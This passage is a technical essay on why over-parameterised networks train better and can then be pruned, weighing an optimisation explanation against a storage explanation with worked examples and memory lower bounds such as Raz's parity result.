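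The theorem covers only the dead ends that a larger network inherits from a smaller one. It doesn't rule out new ones in the larger network or prove that gradient descent will find the global minimum. Adding neurons also worsens some properties that help gradient descent. The loss is bowl-shaped around each global minimum when n = k, but not with any extra neurons, because the solutions then form continuous families along which the loss is flat, and there are directions of negative curvature nearby.

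Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, trace the basic idea to work by Fukumizu and Amari in 2000 and call the new directions "escape dimensions". In their example, a three-neuron network trained to imitate a four-neuron one settled at a mean squared error of about 0.0001. They then repeated the run from the same starting weights, but with one neuron split into two almost identical copies. The larger network followed the same course and slowed down at about the same loss, but then the copies moved apart and the network matched the target. The example demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show that small networks search badly, because matching this target takes four neurons.

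Extra width also increases the number of perfect solutions, because there are many ways for surplus neurons to jointly reproduce one target neuron or cancel each other out. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) describes a count by Şimşek and colleagues, who compared these families of solutions with the families of critical points that a network inherits from smaller ones. The solution families outnumber the critical-point families once the trained network has about 1.5 times as many neurons as the target. This suggests that wider networks are easier to train but doesn't prove it, because the count doesn't measure how likely a random start is to lead to each family.

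However, according to *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026), added width turns only certain spurious minima into saddles, and others survive no matter how much is added. The paper examines when a linear connection from the input straight to the output can remove these remaining minima. The strongest form of the optimisation explanation, that enough parameters always remove spurious minima, is therefore false even for two-layer networks, but the weaker claim that a few extra neurons often help a great deal has good support.

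### From the oversized network back to a small one

These experiments end with a network that is larger than necessary. Easier search can explain why training a large network and then shrinking it beats training a small one only if the good solution still works at the smaller size.

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, carried out both steps. They began with target networks that have one hidden layer and compute deliberately difficult, checkerboard-like functions. For one target with four hidden neurons and four inputs, they trained 20 networks of the same size, and none of them reached zero loss. They then trained 60 larger networks, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons, and shrank them as follows:

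1. Collect the weight vectors of the hidden neurons from several large networks trained on the same target.
2. Group vectors that are nearly the same. A neuron that matches part of the target turns up in network after network, whereas surplus neurons differ from one network to the next.
3. Discard the small or inconsistent groups and replace each remaining group with a single neuron.
4. Train the resulting small network a little more.

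At each of the three larger sizes, this produced a four-neuron network with zero loss, up to the precision of the computer. The method can be used without knowing the target's size in advance. With networks four times as wide as the target, it correctly reconstructed 118 of 150 targets of varying difficulty, and the number of neurons was exactly right in all but seven of those. Most of the remaining targets had many neurons relative to their number of inputs, and even the large networks trained slowly on them.

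The lower loss at the same final size again comes from the search. Every training step used all 30,000 examples, so the networks never had to retain anything from a discarded batch, and the labels contained no noise. Luck doesn't explain the result either, since all 20 attempts with the small network failed. However, the comparison did not equalise computation, and natural data rarely come from a small network that another network could copy exactly.

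Martinelli and colleagues also tried ordinary pruning on the large networks, using the method of Han and colleagues, Frankle and Carbin's procedure and a newer structured method on a target trained on MNIST. None of the three methods reached both a low loss and the target's size. A large network can thus contain the solution to a small problem in a form that deleting weights doesn't recover. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that pruning in stages brings back the difficulties of training a small network, because each cut removes some of the directions that made the search easy.

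### Very wide networks

Separate theoretical work proves that gradient descent minimises the training loss if a network is wide enough. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, considered a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a training set of n examples. They fixed the output weights at random values and trained only the hidden layer. They mainly assumed that no two inputs are parallel, along with some bounds on the size of the inputs and labels.

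Their proof follows the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let uᵢ be the prediction for example i and yᵢ the correct answer. If the steps are very small, the predictions change at the rate

duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ)

where Hᵢⱼ measures how much training on example j moves the prediction for example i. It equals the inner product of the two inputs multiplied by the fraction of hidden neurons that are active on both. Suppose there are two examples whose inputs are perpendicular and of length 1. A random neuron is active on each input about half the time, so H has ½ on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and both errors shrink in proportion to e^(−t/2). If the two inputs were identical but had different labels, H would have an eigenvalue of zero and part of the error would never shrink.

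In general, the training loss falls exponentially to zero as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive number. H can change a lot during training in a narrow network, but in a very wide one, each neuron contributes so little to the output that the network can fit the data while each neuron's weights barely change. Almost all neurons then stay active on the same inputs as at the start, so H hardly changes.

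The required width grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, so for 1,000 examples it is on the order of 10¹⁸ neurons, and other factors increase it further. Du and colleagues expected that a more careful proof could reduce this width. Safran and colleagues point out that theories of this type cannot explain why one or two extra neurons make such a difference, because even learning a single ReLU neuron would require a width exponential in the number of inputs.

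The theorem concerns only training loss. It holds for any labels of bounded size, including random ones, and a network that fits random labels has learned nothing that applies to new examples.

Real networks also don't seem to work this way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to the regime in which the weights barely move. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀,

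f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

so training only adjusts how much weight it gives to a fixed set of random features and discovers no new ones. Chizat and colleagues showed that the cause is the scale of the output more than the number of parameters. If one multiplies the output of almost any model by a large number α, and the output starts at zero, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far.

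They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in both regimes. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7 per cent accuracy on new images with ordinary training but 61.7 per cent in the lazy regime. A widened ResNet reached 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. The lazy networks did worse than older methods with fixed features, which reached 82 to 84 per cent. They also fitted only 61 and 55 per cent of the training images, because some directions of their loss were so much flatter than others that training made little progress along them. So although lazy networks converge in theory, in practice these neither reached a low training loss nor generalised better.

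Lazy training would also make a network harder to shrink. If the weights barely move, their final sizes are mostly the random sizes they started with, so size is a poor guide to which weights can be deleted. The success of pruning the smallest weights therefore suggests that large networks are useful because of training in which the weights do move, which these theorems don't cover.

### A larger pool to choose from

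A large network might also help by offering more neurons from which to build a small one. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2020) analyses a pruning method that starts with an empty network and, at each step, adds the neuron from the large network that lowers the training loss most. The method can add the same neuron more than once. The small network's output is the average of its neurons' outputs.

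For two-layer networks, Ye and colleagues proved that a network of n neurons selected in this way has a training loss of order 1/n² if the large network is big enough to fit the training data even after small changes to the labels. For a network of n neurons trained directly by gradient descent, they used a bound from earlier work of order 1/n + ε, where ε is the loss that an infinitely wide network would have after the same training. If ε is negligible, doubling n divides the first bound by four and the second by two.

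A simple example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the correct output is 0.3 and each available neuron outputs either 0 or 1. If one picks n neurons independently, each with a 30 per cent chance of being a 1, their average has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. Greedy selection adds a 1 whenever the total has fallen too low. The total therefore stays within 0.5 of 0.3n, and the average's squared error is at most 0.25/n². With 100 neurons, that is at most 0.000025, compared with an expected 0.0021 for independent picks. In the theory that gives the slower rate, the neurons of a directly trained network behave roughly like independent picks.

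Ye and colleagues conclude that pruning a large network provably gives better results than direct training. However, they compare upper limits on the two methods' errors, which doesn't prove that direct training does worse, because it might do better than its limit guarantees. They supported the comparison with an experiment on simulated data, in which subnetworks of a 1,000-neuron network followed the 1/n² rate and directly trained networks followed the 1/n rate.

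The fast rate also holds when the large network has random weights and is never trained. The advantage then comes from having many neurons and a good way to choose among them, not from gradient descent working better in a larger space. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the small network can reach lower training loss, but for a different reason than the escape routes described above.

Ye and colleagues found that the trained network's weights do matter. When they pruned MobileNets, which are compact image classifiers, further training from the remaining weights gave much better results than training the same pruned shapes from new random weights. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding for structured pruning. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the methods Liu and colleagues tested made poor use of the information in the large network's weights.

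Frankle and Carbin took the idea of a pool further. They conjectured that SGD itself finds and trains a subset of weights that happen to have good starting values, and that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more such subsets. They found in experiments that winning tickets exist, but they called this broader conjecture untested. As a practical benefit, they hoped engineers could learn to search for winning tickets and prune as early as possible.

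The number of subnetworks grows fast as a layer gets larger. A layer that joins four inputs to four neurons has 16 connections, and there are 12,870 ways to keep exactly eight of them. Doubling the number of neurons to eight gives the layer 32 connections and 10,518,300 ways to keep eight, more than 800 times as many.

If subnetworks were like lottery tickets, the growth in their number would make failure extremely rare. Suppose a four-neuron network fails 90 per cent of the time. An eight-neuron network contains 70 groups of four neurons. If each group succeeded or failed independently and one success were enough, the larger network would fail with probability 0.9⁷⁰, or less than once in 1,000 runs. In their 2026 paper, Martinelli and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with actual training runs for networks learning a four-neuron target. Failures became rarer as the networks grew,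 but far more slowly than predicted.

They also tested whether containing one winning ticket is enough for a larger network to learn. They took starting weights from which a four-neuron network reliably learned the target and added one neuron with random weights. Only about 65 per cent of the five-neuron networks learned the target. The neurons share one output and one loss, so the extra neuron changes the gradients of the other four. Training must also leave the extra neuron with no harmful effect on the output. In a larger image classifier, they restored some of the connections that pruning had removed, with starting values chosen to oppose the winning ticket's first training step, and accuracy fell.

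This is strong evidence against the literal conjecture, but a weaker version may survive. Counting only subnetworks that share no neurons, or treating each neuron as a ticket, predicts a much smaller benefit, and the measured failure rates lie between these two predictions. More random starting neurons may therefore help somewhat by providing extra chances, as well as by opening new directions.

### Sparse training that stalls

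The evidence for escape routes so far comes from small artificial problems. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) looked for them in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They gradually pruned the network by 80 to 98 per cent during training. They then used the resulting masks to train sparse networks from the start, with either the original initial weights or new random ones. These networks ended with clearly higher training loss and lower accuracy than the pruned ones.

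Evci and colleagues first checked whether a sparse network could reach the pruned solution without its loss rising on the way. They measured the training loss along a straight line through weight space, from the sparse network's starting point to the pruned solution. The loss fall was continuous, and the line used only weights the sparse network had, so the missing connections didn't block the path to the good solution. But the loss was almost flat along most of the line and dropped sharply only near the end. SGD moves in the direction where the loss falls fastest, so it was unlikely to follow this line, and it ended at a worse solution.

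They then looked for a path from that worse point to the pruned solution. A straight line between the two crossed a high loss barrier. They also tried curved paths, adjusted to keep the loss as low as possible, but the loss still rose when the removed connections were held at zero. When they let the path use all the connections of the dense network, they consistently found one along which the loss fell almost continuously.

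The optimisation explanation predicts this pattern, in which a point that looks like a dead end in the sparse space has a way out in the dense one. The result is also direct evidence about training loss in a network of practical size. However, failing to find a path doesn't prove that none exists, and Evci and colleagues note that a more complicated curve might work. Their search also used the location of the good solution, which SGD does not have. The result therefore shows that extra dimensions make a route available, but not how often ordinary training would take it.

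### Speed and performance on new data

A network with fewer dead ends can still train more slowly. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, studied a target with one ReLU neuron. When the network being trained also has one neuron, its loss falls exponentially, so each further thousandfold cut in the loss takes about the same number of steps. With two or more neurons, the loss after T steps is proportional to 1/T³, so each further thousandfold cut multiplies the total number of steps by ten.

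The slowdown happens because the extra neurons all have to line up with the target. If two neurons deviate from it in opposite directions, their errors nearly cancel in the output, so the gradient that would correct them is very weak. The same freedom to move in opposite directions lets a split neuron escape a spurious minimum. A single-neuron target has no spurious minimum to escape, so the extra neurons only slow training.

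Other recent theoretical results are mixed. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) analyses single-pass training of networks whose neurons square their input. This training begins with a plateau, a long stretch in which the loss hardly falls. Extra neurons shorten the plateau only moderately, and its length still depends mainly on how complex the target is. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) is more favourable. It shows that wider networks have better-conditioned minima, around which the steepest and flattest directions differ less, so a single learning rate suits them all. Networks trained on house prices and on CIFAR-10 images, without a target network, showed the same improvement. The theory shows that such minima exist, but not that gradient descent ends at them.

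For language models, the direct evidence is stronger than the theory. Li and colleagues' larger RoBERTa models reached a given loss in fewer steps than smaller ones and, within limits, in less time. The slowdown Xu and Du described may matter little for language models, because it affects the final approach to a perfect fit, and engineers normally stop training long before that.

Whether easier optimisation improves performance on new data depends on whether training repeats examples. In single-pass training every batch is new, so a lower loss on incoming batches means better performance on unseen examples, and a small network that gets stuck generalises worse for that reason alone. When training repeats a limited set of examples, networks that fit those examples equally well can generalise differently, as Frankle and Carbin's pruned MNIST networks did. SGD found a perfect fit with or without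 the winning tickets' starting weights, so explaining why the winning tickets generalised better requires explaining which perfect fit SGD found.

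## The storage explanation: parameters hold information until its use is clear

A training program that discards each batch can later use only the information it has kept, however well it searches for better weights. The storage explanation starts from this limit. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, appear to have been the first to state the explanation explicitly. They mention the common view that optimisation is easier in a larger space and suggest another reason for training large networks first: a larger parameter vector lets training encode information "whose relevance to the problem can only be understood later". They give the idea one paragraph and support it with theorems about memory, but no experiments on neural networks.

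Parts of the idea appeared earlier in *Mixing Complexity and its Applications to Neural Networks* (Moshkovitz and Tishby, 2017), which treated SGD as a learner with a fixed amount of memory. A memory of s bits has 2ˢ possible states, and each new example moves the learner from one state to another. If two different sets of examples lead to the same state, the learner can no longer distinguish them. Moshkovitz and Tishby used this to study which problems networks can learn at all, and did not discuss pruning.

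Dullien makes a related suggestion in a comment on the forum LessWrong. A network that has memorised its training data and still has spare capacity can then find general rules that cover parts of the data. Small networks may have done badly in the past because engineers tried to make them generalise without memorising first.

### The argument in steps

1. SGD discards each batch after using it, and in single-pass training no batch comes back.
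2. Only the parameters and the optimiser's running averages carry anything from one step to the next.
3. Some regularities appear only in early and late examples taken together. Training can find them only if traces of the early examples survive until the late ones arrive.
4. A small parameter vector, fitted to whatever is useful now, has little room for traces that have no use yet.
5. A larger vector has room for both.
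6. Once training has found the regularity, the network no longer needs the traces. Engineers can then remove the surplus weights, so the final network can be small.

The first two steps follow from how SGD works, but the rest depend on the data and on how networks use their parameters. Training data may contain few regularities of this kind, and a large network may not use its spare capacity to keep traces of earlier examples.

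### A code that a later document explains

Suppose a language model reads a museum catalogue early in training. The catalogue lists 1,000 objects, each with a four-digit number, such as "bronze lamp, 4172", but doesn't explain the digits. Much later, the model reads a staff guide which explains that the second digit is the room where the object stands. The model can work out that the lamp is in room 1 only if it has kept the lamp's number. Remembering just that museum objects have four-digit numbers isn't enough, however well the model reasons.

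A random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so keeping all the numbers takes about 13,300 bits, while keeping only the rooms takes about 3,300. The model could not have saved space by keeping only the second digits from the start, because any digit might have turned out to matter until the guide arrived. It therefore needs four times as much memory in the middle of training as at the end.

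The gap is much larger in the problem at the centre of Brown and colleagues' paper. In its simplest version, each example consists of a group number and a string of random bits, except that in some groups one position always has the same value. The learner must find these fixed positions so that it can later tell genuine examples from random ones. A simple method keeps the first example from each group and crosses out every position where a later example differs from it. This is how it works for one group with eight-bit strings:

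| Example | Bits | Positions not yet crossed out |
|---|---|---|
| First, kept for reference | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | all eight |
| Second | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 |
| Third | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 3, 7 |
| Fourth | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 |

The third bit always seems to be 1, and a few more examples would rule out coincidence. The learner had to keep all eight bits of the first example because nothing yet distinguished the third from the others.

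With 1,000 groups and 1,000 bits per example, the method needs 2 million bits of memory, half for the reference strings and half for the record of crossed-out positions. The result takes at most about 11,000 bits, because each group needs at most 10 bits to specify a position and one more to give its value. Brown and colleagues proved that every single-pass learner needs roughly 2 million bits of memory in this case when examples are scarce. With ten times as many examples, the learner can work on a tenth of the groups at a time, which cuts the memory about tenfold.

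Most of the stored bits are noise that carries no information about the source of the examples. Brown and colleagues describe storing this noise as a form of memorisation that learning requires at intermediate points, even when the final answer is small.

### The limit in bits

The limit on what training can carry forward is easy to state formally. Let P be all the batches up to some step, S the complete state of training at that step, F all later batches and random choices, and W the final weights. The training program computes W from S and F alone, so

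I(P; W | F) ≤ I(P; S | F) ≤ C

Here I(P; W | F) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that W reveals about P to someone who already knows F. C is the number of bits in S. The first inequality holds because no computation on S can recover information about P that S has lost. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. The second holds because S, being C bits long, can hold at most C bits of information about P. The limit applies to every training method, including ones much better than SGD.

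The formula holds only if S includes everything that affects later steps. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, list the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the order of the remaining data, and any separate store of past examples or results. Given these, the next step doesn't depend on anything else in the run's history.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, use sharper inequalities of the same family to show that, for several simple classification problems, an accurate learner must memorise a lot about its training data when it has few examples, and less as the number grows. It matters for the storage explanation when the learner needs this information, because engineers can prune only what the finished network doesn't need.

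Strictly, C includes every bit the computer uses, typically 16 or 32 per parameter, but networks seem to store much less than that. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for a different set of models. The table assumes 3.6 bits per parameter and a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes. The labels alone take about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10).

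| | 1 million parameters | 10 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 3.6 million bits | 36 million bits |
| Capacity divided by the size of all the labels | 22 | 217 |
| Capacity per image | 72 bits | 720 bits |
| Capacity as a share of the raw pixels | 0.3% | 3% |

The last row assumes the format of CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 by 32 pixels and take 24,576 bits each.

Both networks could store all the labels many times over. Storing them takes about 46,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 210,000 at 0.78 bits. The larger network therefore can't be doing better because the smaller one lacks room for labels. For image classifiers like these, the storage explanation has to be about details of the images, and neither network has room for more than a small part of those.

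Language models have much less storage capacity relative to their data, so storage should matter for them if it matters anywhere. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Xu and colleagues' unpruned network could store about 0.14 bits for each of its 200 billion training tokens, and a network of the pruned size about 0.08.

### Whether gradients record what has no use yet

One objection is that SGD changes the weights only to reduce the current loss, so we shouldn't expect it to store a detail that isn't useful yet.

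However, the gradient doesn't pick out the useful details of an example. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the weight matrix of a linear layer after T training inputs as

W = W₀ + e₁ ⊗ x₁ + e₂ ⊗ x₂ + … + e_T ⊗ x_T

where W₀ holds the starting weights, xₜ is the input to the layer, and eₜ is the error signal at its output, scaled by the learning rate. The symbol ⊗ means that every number in eₜ multiplies every number in xₜ. Suppose a layer has one output, the input is (1, 0, 1) and the error signal is 0.4. The weights then change by (0.4, 0, 0.4). Even if only the first number in the input has anything to do with the right answer, the step records the third one just as strongly.

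The objection is even weaker for a language model, because the model has to predict almost every token of its training text. The digits of the lamp's number count towards the current loss, so memorising them lowers the loss as soon as the catalogue comes up again or another document quotes it. A classifier predicts only the label, so details of the image enter its weights only as a by-product.

A step may write a detail into the weights without later steps preserving it. An example that the network already predicts well has an error signal near zero and leaves almost no trace. Later examples also add their own changes to the same weights. The layer's output for a new input x shows how they interfere:

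W x = W₀ x + (x₁·x) e₁ + (x₂·x) e₂ + … + (x_T·x) e_T

Each stored error signal contributes in proportion to how closely its input matches the new one. Suppose a layer with two inputs has stored the signal a for the input (1, 0) and b for (0, 1). Given (1, 0) again, it returns a, leaving aside the starting weights. If it then stores c for (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) returns a + 0.6c, so the new signal distorts the old one. With a third input, the layer could have stored c for (0, 0, 1) without disturbing a or b. A layer with n inputs can store up to n signals without this interference, which is one sense in which a wider network has more room.

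Irie and colleagues remark that a system that keeps every pair of input and error signal forgets nothing. The actual layer keeps only the sum, and many different lists of pairs give the same sum. At 32 bits per number, a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix takes 32 million bits, whereas a million inputs of 1,000 numbers each take 32 billion. So although every example changes the weights when the network trains on it, the weights can't retain all the examples.

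*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019) gives direct evidence that large networks can store examples in a recoverable form. The paper studied autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. It found that repeatedly feeding an over-parameterised autoencoder's output back in as its next input makes the result settle on one of the training examples. This supports the claim that a large parameter vector has room to store examples. It is weaker evidence that networks keep details without a present use, because autoencoders are trained to reproduce those details.

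### The optimiser's own memory

Training can also store information outside the parameters. With momentum, each step follows a running average of recent gradients, and *Nested Learning* (2025) describes this average as a memory that learns to store gradients. A small network might in principle keep information there until its use is clear.

These averages fade too quickly to be much help. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give a formula for how quickly: if each step multiplies the old average by β before adding the new gradient, a gradient's influence halves every log 0.5 / log β steps. That is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and about 693 for β = 0.999. Even the slower average retains less than a twenty-thousandth of a gradient's original weight after 10,000 steps, and long training runs take hundreds of thousands.

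The number of averages also grows with the network. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two for each parameter, which triples the number of values in the training state. It does this at any network size, so a network with ten times as many parameters still has ten times as much memory.

Some training methods also keep a separate store whose size doesn't depend on the network's, such as a queue of the network's representations of recent examples. If the queue has 65,536 entries and takes in 256 new ones at each step, each entry stays for 256 steps. That is too short to connect documents that appear far apart in training, but a store that held past examples for the whole run would weaken the case for a larger parameter vector.

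### When the data come back

Many pruned networks were trained for several epochs, so information they discarded on one pass was available again on the next. In the museum example, a second pass would solve the problem, because the model would already have read the guide when it returned to the catalogue and would need to record only the second digit of each number.

If the later batches F include everything in P, someone who knows F already knows P, so I(P; W | F) is zero whatever the network's size. The formal limit then places no restriction on what the final network can learn from the early examples. Moshkovitz and Tishby recognised the same gap in the theorems they relied on, which assume that every example is a fresh random draw. In practice, training often repeats the same examples many times.

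The objection doesn't apply to single-pass training, which is common when data are plentiful. Brown and colleagues cite a large language model from 2020 that didn't complete even one pass through some of its text collections. They also conjecture that making *a* passes over *n* examples is no more useful than making a single pass over *a* × *n* fresh ones. In the problem with 1,000 groups, ten passes would let the learner handle a tenth of the groups in each pass, so it would still need about a tenth of the memory. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general.

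The storage explanation is much more plausible for language models than for image classifiers that train on the same small collection of images for a hundred epochs or more, because a small network that sees the same data many times can learn different things from it on each pass.

### Whether training can use what the network has stored

The most serious objection is that parameters can hold information without it being useful. Irie and colleagues acknowledge, about their own formula, that a memory that stores everything isn't necessarily better than a small one, because the network also needs a good way to retrieve what it has stored. If a new input is perpendicular to a stored one, the product xₜ·x is zero and the stored signal contributes nothing. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) likewise notes that linear layers retain information about all their training inputs but may lose access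 to it, at least temporarily.

Language models have this problem. A model that has learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer the question "Whom did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in its context (the text it is currently processing), it answers both easily. Its parameters hold the fact, since it can answer the first question, but it may not retrieve that fact for the second. The museum example is harder because the model has to combine the lamp's number with a rule from another document.

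Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, see such failures as part of a general weakness. The title refers to experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water, but went straight to the right place when they were later hungry or thirsty. Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly lack this ability, because they learn information only as far as it bears on the current task and apply it later only if the new task prompts them to.

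To test a remedy, they gave a model an idealised retrieval system that put relevant past examples back into its context during both training and testing. This helped with many of the tasks the model had failed. So the examples contained the information the model needed, but ordinary training on them had not made that information available to it.

This is strong but not decisive evidence against assuming that a network can use whatever it stores. Lampinen and colleagues cite studies in which language models used facts from other training documents, or ran functions after seeing only their code in training, although success rates were usually low. Also, the models in these tests had to use the information at once, whereas the storage explanation allows for more training after the information's relevance becomes clear.

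Suppose the training data after the staff guide include the rooms of 100 of the museum's 1,000 objects. If the network still links each object to its number, it can learn from those 100 to read off the second digit, and then place the other 900 correctly. If it has lost the numbers, it can only memorise the 100 rooms. Gradient descent might lead it to memorise them even when the numbers are available, since that also lowers the loss. Experiments are needed to find out which happens.

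### What would count for and against it

The storage and optimisation explanations agree that a large network should often do better, and that pruning it too early should do harm. They differ on what should happen in other experiments:

| Experiment | If large networks help by storing information | If they help only by making the search easier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute every step from all the data | The advantage of size disappears | The advantage remains |
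| Let a small network revisit past examples | It catches up, at least partly | It stays at a poor solution |
| Withhold early examples that a later task needs | A large network loses its advantage on that task | A large network still does better |
| In single-pass training, use few connections but keep changing which ones | The sparse network falls short of the large one | The sparse network can match it |

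The experiments of Safran and Shamir and of Martinelli and colleagues bear on the first row. Larger networks did better in both, even though they had no information to store, so storage can't be the only reason that size helps. For the same reason, these experiments don't show whether storage helps elsewhere.

Training with few connections throughout is a more direct challenge to the storage explanation, because the training state is small at every step. *Dynamic parameter reallocation improves trainability of deep convolutional networks* (2018) argues that moving a sparse network's connections during training improves it as much as over-parameterisation does, and supports this with tests on CIFAR-10. If so, these networks don't need a large parameter vector to hold information until later. But image classifiers usually make many passes over CIFAR-10, so they see the same images again and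 have little need to store information about them. The same result in single-pass training would be much stronger evidence against the storage explanation.

In comparisons at equal data, Xu and colleagues' pruned language models had a smaller and less consistent lead than one might expect if spare capacity during training were very valuable. However, these models started with only about twice as many parameters as they kept, and the tests of common sense and reading may depend little on connections between distant documents.

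Evidence for the storage explanation would have to show that information about individual early examples builds up in the weights, contributes to something the network learns later, and can then be removed with little loss in performance. A rise and fall in memorised detail isn't enough, since a network could memorise examples, discard them and learn the general rule without their help.

The museum example suggests a way to test the missing link. Two large networks of the same shape would train on the same data, except that one would get the real catalogue and the other a catalogue of different objects. Both would then train on the guide and learn the rooms of 100 objects from the real catalogue. Both have the same number of directions to move in, so if the first placed the remaining 900 objects more accurately, the stored numbers would be the reason. Repeating the test with smaller networks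 would show whether size matters. According to the storage explanation, the benefit of the real catalogue should shrink as the networks get smaller, even at sizes that could still hold all 1,000 rooms.

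## What is proved about learning with limited memory

The model in the museum example needed more memory in the middle of training than at the end. Some standard mathematical problems have the same property, and researchers have proved for several of them that no learning method can avoid it. In these proofs, a learner is any procedure that reads examples one at a time and keeps a limited number of bits between them. It can do unlimited computation on each example.

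### Exact linear regression in one pass

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The least-squares answer is the list of weights w with the smallest total squared error. At that point the slope with respect to each weight is zero, which gives d equations:

A w = b, with Aᵢⱼ = Σₜ xₜᵢ xₜⱼ and bᵢ = Σₜ xₜᵢ yₜ

where t runs over the examples. A program can add each example to the running totals in A and b, discard it, and solve the equations at the end. Suppose there are two inputs and two examples, (1, 2) with y = 1 and (2, 1) with y = 5. The totals are A₁₁ = 5, A₁₂ = 4, A₂₂ = 5, b₁ = 11 and b₂ = 7, and the solution is w = (3, −1). The program kept five numbers to find two.

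With 1,000 inputs, the answer is 1,000 numbers, but the program needs 501,500 totals: one for the square of each input (1,000), one for the product of each pair of different inputs (1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500), and one for the product of each input with y (1,000).

A learner that must be exact has to keep all of these totals until the data end. Suppose two sets of early examples had different totals but left the learner in the same state. The learner would then give the same answer for both sets, whatever examples came next. But the right answer is (A + A′)⁻¹(b + b′), where A and b are the totals of the early examples and A′ and b′ are those of the later ones. For some later examples, this answer differs between the two sets, so the learner would get at least one of them wrong.

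### Parity learning

In parity learning, the learner has to find a hidden string h of n bits. Each example is a random string a of n bits, labeled 1 if the number of positions where both a and h have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. If h is 101, then 110 has label 1 and 111 has label 0.

Each example is an equation about the n hidden bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A learner can store slightly more than n examples and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove one unknown at a time. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) gives the memory used by this method as (n + 1)² bits. For 100 hidden bits, that is 10,201 bits of memory.

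In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) mentions a version that uses less memory, in which the learner simplifies the equations as they arrive. Suppose h is 101 and the first example is 110 with label 1. The learner stores h₁ = h₂ + 1. The next example, 101 with label 0, gives h₁ + h₃ = 0. Substituting the stored equation gives h₂ = h₃ + 1, so h₁ = h₃. The third example, 010 with label 0, gives h₂ = 0, so h₃ = 1 and h₁ = 1.

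After k useful examples, the learner has k equations that express the first k bits in terms of the other n − k. Each equation takes n − k + 1 bits. About half the examples don't help with the next bit and the learner discards them, so it needs about 2n in all. For n = 100, the memory grows and then shrinks:

| Useful examples so far | Bits stored |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 25 | 1,900 |
| 50 | 2,550 |
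| 75 | 1,950 |
| 100 | 100 |

A learner can also find the string with little more than 100 bits of memory by testing one candidate at a time and moving to the next when an example contradicts it. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates (about 10³⁰), so it would need an impossibly large number of examples.

Raz proved that little compromise is possible between these two approaches. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. Formally, for each c below 1/20 there is a positive number α such that a learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) examples finds h with a probability of at most about 2^(−αn). The theorem doesn't give a useful value of α, so it describes what happens as n grows but sets no firm limit at n = 100.

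### Why a small memory isn't enough

The proof works by counting memory states. A memory of B bits has 2ᴮ states, and Raz first considers learners in which each state stands for a set of equations that h satisfies. For example, when n = 100, one state might stand for 20 particular equations. To reach that state, the learner must read examples that bring it closer to those 20 equations.

Most examples don't bring the learner closer to the chosen state. Before reaching that state, the learner holds at most 20 equations of its own. An example brings it closer only if the example's string is a combination of strings from those equations and the 20 target ones. There are at most 2⁴⁰ such combinations among 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so the chance is at most 1 in 2⁶⁰. The learner needs 20 such examples, so even with a million examples, its chance of reaching this particular state is below 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰.

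A learner with 700 bits of memory has only 2⁷⁰⁰ states. Even summed over all those states and every point in the data, the chance that the learner ever holds 20 equations is negligible, so at least 2⁸⁰ candidates for h almost certainly remain. With several thousand bits, the learner has enough states to include one for whichever equations turn up.

The harder part of the proof extends this to learners that store something other than equations. Raz shows that a learner that stores equations can closely imitate any other learner, but it needs many more states, which is one reason the constant in the theorem is as small as 1/25.

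### Reading the data again

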